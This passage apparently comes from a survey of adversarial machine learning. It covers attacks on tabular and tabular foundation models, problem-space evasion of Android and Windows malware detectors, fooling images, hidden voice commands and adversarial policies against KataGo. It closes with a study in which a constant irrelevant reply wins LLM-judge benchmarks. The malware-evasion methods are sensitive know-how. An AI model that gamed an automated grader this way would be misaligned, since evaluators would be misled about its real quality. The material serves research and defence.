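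After adversarial training, each phishing model's two figures were within three percentage points of each other. But VIME still caught 65.5% of bad loans when the attack ignored the rules and 10.4% when it followed them, so a defender can't rely on adversarial training to make the easier test accurate.

### Strong models or a weak attack?

CAA keeps the limit on L2 distance used in attacks on images. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is well established and because nobody had checked the alternatives against human judgement. They describe the limit as a measure of imperceptibility, though a botnet operator doesn't need changes to traffic to be imperceptible.

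The limit also restricts some changes much more than others. In the three-feature loan example, asking for $5,000 instead of $20,000 moves the record by 0.42, which is within the limit of 0.5. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone moves a one-hot record by 1.41. If the benchmark measures categories this way, an attacker can't change any of them, however easy the change would be in reality.

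For many models, the result depends largely on the choice of 0.5 as the perturbation limit. STG was the most robust phishing-detection model without adversarial training, but its robust accuracy fell from 58.0% to 16.1% when *Constrained Adaptive Attack* doubled the limit to 1, and to zero at a limit of 5.

The search can also become less effective as the limit grows. On credit data, STG's robust accuracy fell to 38.5% at a limit of 1 but rose to 48.9% at a limit of 5. True robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows, so the attack must have failed at the larger limit on some records where it had succeeded at the smaller one.

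Attacks can also succeed much more often when given more computing time. An RLN botnet detector seemed almost invulnerable after the usual 100 generations of MOEVA, with 94.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 24.1% after 200 generations and to zero after 1,000. Two other botnet models still had about 95% accuracy after the longest search, which is better evidence of robustness, but not proof.

The malware results need the same caution. Four of the five malware models without adversarial training lost at most one percentage point under CAA, and TabNet fell from 99% to 97%. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust and leave them out of their later tests of defences. But the features include the software libraries that a program imports. If the benchmark records each import as 0 or 1, adding one moves the record by 1, twice the distance limit. Most of the 24,222 features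 also appear in all seven relations, so a general search can hardly change anything without breaking one. A malware author who knows how to add harmless content to a program doesn't have to search this way. The small losses may therefore be due as much to the limitations of CAA as to the robustness of the detectors.

If the researchers leave out a rule that a real lender enforces, CAA can count a record as a successful attack even though the lender would reject it, which can make the model look weaker than it is. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe another attack, CaFA, that infers the rules from the data, but they couldn't use it on these datasets because there were too many rules.

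### Models that learn from the table they are given

Their own experiments study a newer kind of model, the tabular foundation model. This is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that its developers have already trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. A user gives it a table of labelled records, called the context, along with the records to classify, and it classifies them without further training.

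Djilani and colleagues used CAA to attack two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The botnet and malware tables have more features than the models can handle, so the study covers only the credit, phishing and intensive care tables. It also includes random forests and XGBoost, two widely used methods based on decision trees. CAPGD doesn't work on those because they have no usable gradients. Each cell below gives the clean figure followed by the robust one, again for the attacked class only.

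| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, hardened context | 60.4% → 41.2% | 96.2% → 69.4% | 70.7% → 51.5% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| TabICL, hardened context | 60.3% → 39.6% | 97.3% → 75.6% | 76.2% → 54.7% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
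| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Almost every undefended model did badly, which is a fairer summary than the paper's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones. That conclusion is true in comparison with STG, but on phishing both foundation models withstood the attack better than XGBoost did.

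These figures are for an attacker who knows the model's weights and its entire context. When Djilani and colleagues built the attacks with only a tenth of the context, TabPFNv2's robust figure on credit was 46.0% instead of 9.2%. When they used a different sample of loans from the same source, it was 32.6%, although this varied a lot between runs. On the intensive-care data, a tenth of the context was nearly as useful to the attacker as all of it.

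Attackers who can't inspect the target model can also build their attacks on a foundation model, which is convenient because it doesn't need training. On the intensive care data, attacks built on TabICL reduced the random forest's figure from 49.3% to 27.7% and XGBoost's from 80.4% to 56.7%. Attacks built on the random forest were less effective against XGBoost, reducing its figure only to 72.3%. Foundation models weren't always the best substitute, though, since attacks built on an ordinary TabNet reduced the random forest's figure to 11.9%.

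One of the transfer results casts doubt on the table above. On credit data, attacking the random forest directly reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, but records that CAA had built to fool VIME reduced it to 6.5%. Those records satisfied the same rules and distance limit, so the direct attack could have found them but didn't. The random forest's apparent advantage over XGBoost on credit data is therefore mostly due to the direct attack missing records that would have worked.

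### Defending through the context

The hardened rows in the table come from a defence that changes the model's context but not its weights. Djilani and colleagues split the context into five parts. They attack the records in one part while the model uses the other four as its context, then replace that part with the attacked records and their correct labels. They repeat this for each part, going through the whole context up to 20 times. Each new attack starts from the original record and stays within a distance of 0.3, so the changes don't accumulate.

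This worked much better than adversarially training the weights, which raised TabPFNv2's robust figure on credit only from 9.0% to 12.0%. It also barely changed overall accuracy without an attack, which fell from 68.1% to 67.5% on credit and from 96.4% to 95.3% on phishing.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), may help explain why the context matters so much. They found that TabPFNv2's predictions closely match a weighted vote among the context records, with most of the weight on a few that the network treats as similar to the new one. If the context includes attacked records with the right labels, the nearest neighbours of a newly attacked record may include some of them. By their account, the predictions of TabICLv2, a later version of TabICL, instead match a rule that averages the context records of each class and picks the class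 with the closest average. Attacked records would shift those averages, but it's less clear why that should help as much.

After adversarial training, some conventional models still do better than the foundation models. TabTransformer reached 69.9% on credit in the same study, compared with 41.2% for the hardened TabPFNv2. However, the foundation models were more consistent, and neither collapsed as STG did on credit.

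The defence's success also depends on which attack produces the new context. Djilani and colleagues repeated the defence using CAPGD, which is faster than CAA, to produce the context. On phishing, TabPFNv2 then caught 94.7% of the addresses when tested against CAPGD, up from 47.6%. Against CAA, the same hardened model caught 25.9%, almost exactly the same as with no defence.

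## What must an attack on a malware detector preserve?

When Simonetto and colleagues attacked malware detectors, each attack produced a list of 24,222 numbers. A malware author needs an actual program that yields those numbers when the detector reads it and still does its job on the victim's machine.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why it is hard to turn numbers back into a program. They call the set of real programs the problem space and write $\varphi$ for the function that turns a program $z$ into its feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker who has found a promising vector $x + \delta$ wants to invert $\varphi$ to get a program, but for most detectors nobody can. Two very different apps can have the same vector if the detector only records which permissions, web addresses and function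 calls an app contains. Some vectors match no program, such as one with a function call but none of the components that the call needs.

Attacks on images avoid most of this trouble. The attacker can set each pixel independently, so the altered list of pixel values is itself the altered picture. A program has no equivalent of making one pixel slightly brighter, because it can't contain a fraction of a function call.

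Even when a detector reads a file's raw bytes and the attacker can write any byte, one wrong byte may stop the program from running. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways attackers can deal with this. They can make invasive changes and run every variant to see whether it still works, which takes a lot of computing time, or change only the parts of the file that don't affect how it runs. The text strings in the Cylance bypass were a change of the second kind.

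### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to add a function call that the detector associates with harmless apps. The call needs valid parameters, which may need other objects, which may need code from elsewhere. The detector may count any of these as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$. The attacker wants to change the features from $x$ to $x + \delta$ but gets $x + \delta + \eta$. Because $\eta$ depends on what the program needs to be valid, it may move the detector's score in either direction.

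*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a detector that has three features. Suppose the features have weights of −0.5, 1 and 1. The detector adds the weights of the features present, subtracts 0.8, and reports malware if the result is above zero. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the effects in the original example. The malicious app has only the second feature, so its vector is (0, 1, 0) and its score is 0.2. The attacker can make one change.

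Adding the first feature lowers the score by 0.5, to −0.3, which is enough to evade the detector, and it has no side effect. Hiding the second feature would lower the score by 1, to −0.8, if nothing else changed, but the code that hides it adds the third feature. The vector becomes (0, 0, 1), the score is 0.2 again, and the detector still reports malware.

An attacker who knows the side effects can include them in the calculation. Scano and colleagues put them in a matrix $E$, with a row for each feature and a column for each change that the attacker could make to the program. An entry is 1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. Multiplying the weights $w$ by this matrix gives the real effect of each change:

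$$w^\top E = (-0.5,\; 1,\; 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (-0.5,\; 0)$$

Of the two changes, only the first works. If a detector adds up weights, the attacker can choose the changes that lower the score most. For other models, the attacker makes a few changes, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Pierazzi and colleagues thought that attackers generally couldn't work out side effects in advance, partly because the same code can have different side effects in different programs. Scano and colleagues found that attackers could do this for Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector that adds up weights in this way, just by matching the names of features to the names of the components being changed. But Pierazzi and colleagues moved large pieces of code from one app to another, which brings in many other components. Scano and colleagues mostly added or hid single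 items, whose effects are much easier to list.

### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack of this kind to specify four things.

| Constraint | What it specifies | In their own attack on Android detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$ | The changes that the attacker can make | Adding code, never removing any |
| Preserved semantics, $\Upsilon$ | Tests on which the original and the altered program must behave alike | The added code never runs |
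| Plausibility, $\Pi$ | Tests, usually by a person, of whether the program looks real | The added code comes from real apps |
| Robustness to preprocessing, $\Lambda$ | Clean-up steps, without machine learning, that must not undo the attack | Tools that remove unused code should leave it in place |

The attacker then looks for a sequence of changes $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} [\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![T(z)]\!]^{\tau} & \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon \\ \pi(T(z)) = 1 & \text{for every test } \pi \in \Pi \\ A(T(z)) = T(z) & \text{for every clean-up step } A \in \Lambda \end{cases}$$

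Here $f$ is the detector's score, which is below zero when the detector accepts the program as harmless. The double brackets stand for what the program does during a test. Unlike the standard problem, this one has no limit on distance, so the attacker may change the program as much as they like as long as it passes the tests.

The definition relies on tests because no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave the same way. "Preserved" therefore means only that the tests found no difference, and a program that has stopped working can still pass a weak set of tests.

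Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that if no permitted feature vector fools the detector, then no permitted program does either. They prove the converse for cases where the attacker can carry out every permitted change to the vector exactly, without side effects. Images come close to meeting this condition, but programs usually don't. A failed attack on the vectors alone therefore shows that a detector is safe only if the search is exhaustive and the permitted vectors include everything that a real program could produce. The tests by Simonetto and colleagues don't meet the second requirement, because their distance limit excludes some vectors that real programs could produce.

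### Transplanting code from harmless apps

To show that such attacks were practical, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attack on each detector started from the apps it had detected.

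The attack copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It first collects pieces of code containing features that the detector weights strongly as harmless, along with everything each piece depends on. It puts each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it adds, and discards the piece if those features look malicious overall. It then adds the most useful pieces to the malware until the detector's score is low enough. The added code is guarded by a condition that is always false, so it never runs, but a program that analyses the app without running it can't easily detect this.

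In each of four settings, which paired the two detectors with a more and a less ambitious target score, every app that the transplanting tool altered evaded the detector. With the tool's failures included, the success rate falls from 100% to 89.5% in the easiest setting and 73.3% in the hardest. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, as its designers intended, but the altered apps were about as large and complex as those that evaded Drebin, because one piece of transplanted code can change many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as the L0 norm does, overstated how well Sec-SVM protects against a real attacker.

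They argued that the malware still worked because the attack only adds code that never runs. They also installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a simulated phone. They called this a smoke test, a quick check for serious damage, and acknowledged that it couldn't explore everything an app does.

### Apps that install but don't work

Scano and colleagues reran the released code on 100 malicious apps. It built only 4 altered apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. The transplanting tool couldn't handle the always-false condition in the form the code produced.

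After a small repair, the code built all 100 apps, and all of them installed. But none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues then tested would run. The tool had added faulty copies of some of Android's own components, and Android rejected them when the apps started. A second repair removed these components. All 50 apps then ran without a fatal error, and 32 of them kept their original behaviour, according to the table of results. (The text of the paper gives 38.)

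| Attack | Passed the installation test | Ran without fatal errors | Kept the traced behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

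ADE is an attack from 2020 that adds and hides individual components. It couldn't build any apps from the new data, so Scano and colleagues tested altered apps that ADE's developers had published. Scano and colleagues developed the DroidBreaker attack themselves.

The results for the original code don't prove that the first experiment went equally badly. Scano and colleagues found that the transplants depended heavily on the versions of several software tools, and they chose a configuration after contacting Pierazzi and colleagues and trying several. Research code often stops working as the tools it depends on change. The crashes at startup are harder to reconcile with the original report, in which the altered apps installed and started on an emulator. Nobody has established whether those apps had the same fault.

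The last column comes from a stricter test. Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes each, while software worked through the buttons and menus in a fixed order. They recorded calls to security-related Android functions, such as storage and networking. An altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, didn't run any of the injected function calls, and made the calls seen in the original.

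Installation tests miss most of these problems because Android checks much of an app's code only when the app loads it. An app can also start normally while the malicious part, which often runs in the background, no longer works. If the researchers count every installed app that evades the detector as a success, they overstate the result, since the real success rate is

$$\Pr(\text{evades}) \times \Pr(\text{works} \mid \text{evades})$$

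For the transplants after the second repair, this gives 100% × 64% = 64%. Scano and colleagues made the same correction for AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023. It evaded Drebin for 84% of the apps, but they estimate that only 48% would both evade the detector and work. For DroidBreaker, the correction lowers the figure from 94% to 86%. These black-box estimates use each attack's average share of working apps, so they may be too high if the apps that need the most changes are also the most likely to break.

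If an attack makes a malicious app crash on startup, the app no longer delivers its payload, so a detector that labels it harmless is arguably correct.

The stricter test isn't conclusive either. Four minutes may be too short for malware that waits before it acts, and an app can fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that also broke when Scano and colleagues took them apart and reassembled them unchanged. In the other two, the tracing software couldn't record all the calls. Scano and colleagues blame the transplant failures on the always-false conditions, which they think affected the rest of the app. They don't report how often two runs of the same unaltered app produce different calls. Some of those failures could therefore be noise, though noise can't explain why all 50 apps crashed before the second repair.

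### Fewer changes, fewer side effects

DroidBreaker's apps probably break less often because it changes so little. With full knowledge of the detector, it evaded Drebin by changing one feature on average, and Sec-SVM by changing 6.2. These counts are as low as those of an attack that edits only the feature vector and ignores side effects.

The repaired transplants changed an average of 20.7 features for Drebin instead of the planned 5.0. The other 15 or so came from components that the transplanting tool added automatically. The test in a nearly empty app was supposed to reveal these additions but didn't. In the apps themselves, the transplants changed an average of 914 components and increased the file size by 24%, compared with 8.6 components and 0.2% for DroidBreaker.

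DroidBreaker also has a black-box version that uses only the detector's score. It mixes and mutates sets of changes, like the genetic search on tabular data. With ten queries per app, it evaded detection for an average of 96% of apps from 2018 across four detectors, and 85% of apps from 2020 to 2022 across three. With the same number of queries, AdvDroidZero's rates were 68.5% and 11%. These rates are from before the correction for broken apps.

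Scano and colleagues then tried the black-box version on about 70 commercial scanners through VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products at once. On average, 27% of the scanners detected the original apps, and 13% detected them after the attack.

Replacing the apps' digital signatures caused part of the drop. Every Android app carries a signature, and an altered app needs a new one. When Scano and colleagues replaced the signature and left the app's code alone, average detection fell from 27% to 22%, presumably because some scanners recognise particular files. The changes to the apps account for the other 9 of the 14 percentage points. Even at an average of 13%, about nine scanners still detected a typical app, so the attack would fail against a defender who blocks anything that several scanners flag.

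### Rewriting instructions in Windows programs

Adding code that never runs is convenient, but a defender may be able to find and remove it. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) instead changed the instructions that Windows programs actually run, to attack three neural networks that read a program's raw bytes.

They adapted tools that security researchers had built to protect software. These tools produce many versions of a program that do the same thing with different instructions, which makes it harder for an intruder to exploit any one version. For example, a tool can replace an instruction that subtracts 4 from a number with one that adds −4. It can also reorder instructions that don't depend on each other, or move some to another part of the file and fill the gap with instructions that have no overall effect.

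The attack goes through the program one function at a time and proposes a random change of this kind. Let $\delta$ be the resulting change in the numbers with which the network represents the function's bytes, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's loss with respect to those numbers. The attack keeps the change only if

$$g \cdot \delta > 0$$

which means that the change moves the program roughly in the direction that raises the loss. The attack never has to turn a feature vector into a program, because it starts with a working program and chooses between versions that should also work. In the black-box version, it asks the detector for a new score after each proposed change and keeps the change if the score improves.

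Lucas and colleagues tested each network on 100 malicious programs that it had confidently detected. With random changes, no more than four of the 100 programs evaded any network, even when 200 variants of each were tried. When the attack used the gradient to choose changes and could enlarge the file by up to 5%, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for every program except one. The black-box version succeeded for 95%, 92% and 59% of the programs, depending on the network.

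The gap between random and guided changes was much smaller for commercial scanners. Lucas and colleagues submitted 95 malicious programs to the 68 scanners then on VirusTotal. The median program set off 55 scanners in its original form, 42 or 43 after random changes, and between 33 and 36 after the guided attack. Random changes alone accounted for more than half of the drop, a larger share than re-signing did on Android. The guided attack targeted the three research networks, not the scanners, so its further effect suggests that some commercial products share the networks' weaknesses. The 15 products whose makers advertise machine learning were especially easy to fool, and the median number of detections among them fell from 12 to between 7 and 9.

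The evidence that the altered programs worked is weaker than for DroidBreaker. Lucas and colleagues checked ten harmless programs by hand, ran the built-in tests of another, and used a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing malware, to compare ten malicious programs before and after alteration. All ten malicious programs tried to reach the same internet addresses and use the same files both times. But if 26% of all altered programs were broken, a random sample of ten would contain no broken ones about one time in 20. The attack's design should preserve function, but the same was true of the Android transplants, so the design alone doesn't show that the programs worked.

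### Does the program have to convince an analyst?

Scano and colleagues accept the first two of the four constraints but do not accept the other two as strict requirements. They disagree with Pierazzi and colleagues mainly about plausibility.

Pierazzi and colleagues require that the altered program look real to an analyst who inspects it. They have in mind a criminal service that alters malware in bulk, where obvious traces could expose the whole operation. They avoided obfuscation (rewriting code so that it is hard to read) because antivirus companies often treat it as a sign of malware. They argued that their altered apps were plausible because nearly all the added code came from real apps. They also compared the altered apps with harmless ones on measures such as size, and found that most of the altered apps were within the normal range.

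Scano and colleagues reply that fooling a detector and fooling a person are different goals, and note that Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attack had to be imperceptible. They add that nobody has asked analysts whether the transplanted apps look real. The always-false conditions in the transplants are also a form of obfuscation, which Pierazzi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

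Lucas and colleagues compressed their malicious programs with a popular packing tool, which hides the contents from anyone who reads the file without running it. The median number of scanners that detected a program rose from 55 to 59. Conspicuous obfuscation can therefore backfire, but here it did so because more scanners detected the programs, and an attacker has to evade scanners in any case. The result doesn't show that the program must also convince a person.

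An analyst's opinion matters only if the scanner passes some cases to a person, as the phishing detector studied by Apruzzese and colleagues does. An odd-looking program may then get past the model but be caught by the analyst. As with fraud, the attacker can weigh that risk against the gain.

The disagreement over preprocessing is similar. Scano and colleagues point out that no published malware detector based on machine learning does the clean-up that would supposedly undo simple attacks, and that finding code that never runs is difficult and error-prone. But some clean-up is easy. Lucas and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that adds carefully chosen bytes to the end of a file. It fooled the networks at least 98% of the time, but a defender can counter it by blanking out the parts of the file that contain no instructions. An attack that clean-up would undo still works until a defender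 adds that clean-up, so this constraint mostly affects how long an attack remains useful.

Plausibility would be fairly easy to test. Quiring and colleagues altered source code to disguise who had written it, then asked developers whether the result looked like a person's work. Researchers could similarly show malware analysts a mix of altered and unaltered apps, but neither Pierazzi and colleagues nor Scano and colleagues report doing so.

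## What happens when the attacker may submit any input at all?

Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything, which makes them an unconstrained attacker in the classification by Gilmer and colleagues. This attacker cares only about the system's output, so the input can be meaningless to people. A malware author is more constrained because the input must still be a working program.

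### Images and sounds that mean nothing to a person

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to make such inputs for image classifiers. The algorithm altered images at random and kept a new one whenever the network's confidence in some class was higher than for any earlier image. In every run against a network that recognises handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, an unrecognisable image that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

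A network trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed each pixel separately, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then used a small formula to compute every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

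Many of these images contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. The algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so it could leave out the rest of the object.

The way classifiers calculate confidence helps to explain the high figures. Suppose a model tells sevens from ones by a single score $s$, and its confidence that an image is a seven is

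$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If real sevens score about 4, the model is 98.2% confident that they are sevens. A strange input that scores 10 gets 99.995% confidence, even if it is far from anything in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks divide the whole space of possible images among the classes, so each class gets a region much larger than the part its real examples occupy. An image can therefore be deep inside the "starfish" region but far from any photograph of a starfish.

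Speech recognition has a similar weakness. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) looked for sounds that a device would obey but its owner wouldn't understand. The sound didn't have to resemble an original. It had to be unlike speech, because an owner who recognised a command could cancel it. (If nobody is in earshot, the attacker can simply speak.)

Carlini and colleagues' black-box attack distorted recorded commands while trying to keep the features that speech recognisers use. Phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 95% of trials, while people understood it only 22% of the time. The attack failed to hide "call 911" from people, who understood the distorted version 94% of the time, more often than the clear recording. The researchers had thought the distorted version was unintelligible, and suggest that American listeners may find the phrase especially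 easy to recognise.

A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, did much better. Sphinx recognised one hidden command in 82 of 100 attempts, but only one of 377 human transcriptions of the hidden commands had the right meaning. People got 74% of ordinary recordings right. Sphinx used older statistical methods instead of a neural network, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

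### Training an opponent to beat one player

Games suit this kind of attack because their rules define what an attacker may do and what counts as success. The attacker may make any legal move and succeeds by winning, however odd the play looks. Judging whether the attack worked therefore doesn't require a limit on how far an input may differ from an original.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied games between simulated robots. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an adversarial policy is one an attacker trains only to make a particular opponent, the victim, play badly. Earlier attacks on game-playing systems had mostly altered the victim's observations directly. Gleave and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the pixels in its camera image. Their attacker can influence what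 the victim observes only by acting in the game.

The victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ stays fixed. If $T$ gives the next state of the game from the current state $s$ and both players' actions, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ is the victim's. The victim has become part of the environment, so the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds actions that earn a reward by trial and error. Here the reward comes from winning. The attacker sees the victim's actions but not its weights.

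In one game, a runner wins by crossing a line and a blocker wins by preventing it. The adversarial blocker fell over, lay contorted and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games. An ordinary blocker, trained by playing against runners, won 47%. The adversarial blocker trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the runner it was attacking.

To find out why the runner lost, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The adversarial blocker had therefore won almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

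These victims played worse than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It can also search through possible continuations before it moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of steps KataGo examines, and it plays better with more visits. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which one might expect to expose any weakness an opponent could exploit.

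The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Wang and colleagues started with an untrained network and had it play repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, training it only on its own side's moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo, and later ones were stronger and searched more.

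The first attack beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. In Go, two passes in a row end the game, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use. The attack took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

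They repeated the training against the patched program and found the cyclic attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker places a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the attacker captures the ring, often just one move before.

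The cyclic attack also worked against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's search for each move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. The last two rows are based on few games, so the true rate in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

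The attacker loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat this as a test of whether they have found an attack, since a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would be a stronger player. They criticise an attack by Lan and colleagues that inserts two extra moves into a position, because one of those moves is KataGo's, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

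One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs. The trained attacker did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

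### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This nearly eliminated the original attacker's wins, but after the attacker was trained further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

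Their second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which was its opponent in 18% of the training games, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because the developer of KataGo had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate large groups badly.

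They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacked by the last round's attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
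| Nine rounds, attacked by a separately trained attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence and attacker | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. The gift attack was new, but most of the others were variations on the cyclic attack with differently shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to people and barely affect how hard the attack is to stop. After nine rounds of training on such attacks, KataGo still didn't reliably handle the next variation.

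The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks aren't the cause, but the transformer program was far weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search. According to the project's website, it is "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits, while KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level. Tseng and colleagues also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack. They think self-play training is a likelier cause, because an opponent that plays the same way may never exploit a shared mistake.

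The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it hardly ever won once that program searched 4,096 positions. Protecting KataGo against any one fixed attacker took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defensive training in the nine-round experiment. The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so these figures don't cover later ones.

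Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the program is far stronger than any person and its opponent has few legal moves each turn. They expect more open-ended systems to be harder to protect. Wang and colleagues are more cautious because Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and they call for tests on other games.

Researchers have since looked for ways to find such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game settings in which a given player does badly, without training an opponent. MADRID uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of one, like the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues used to evolve images for all the classes at once.

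*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate the moves of a game one after another. The attacker plays only legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. If $M$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply and $W$ is the set of legal replies, one of the attacks chooses the legal move $a_{k+1}$ with the highest value of

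$$\max_{a_{k+2} \notin W(a_1 \ldots a_{k+1})} M(a_{k+2} \mid a_1 \ldots a_{k+1})$$

This is the probability of the most likely illegal reply. An illegal move is a mistake under the rules of the game, so the test needs neither an original game nor a person to label the answers.

### Graders that accept empty answers

A language model accepts almost any text, including text that means nothing to a reader. This matters when developers use one model to grade another's answers because it is cheaper than paying people, since only the grade counts and often nobody reads the answers.

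*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question. It still got top-ranked results on three popular benchmarks, with a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rate already includes a correction meant to stop models from winning with longer answers.

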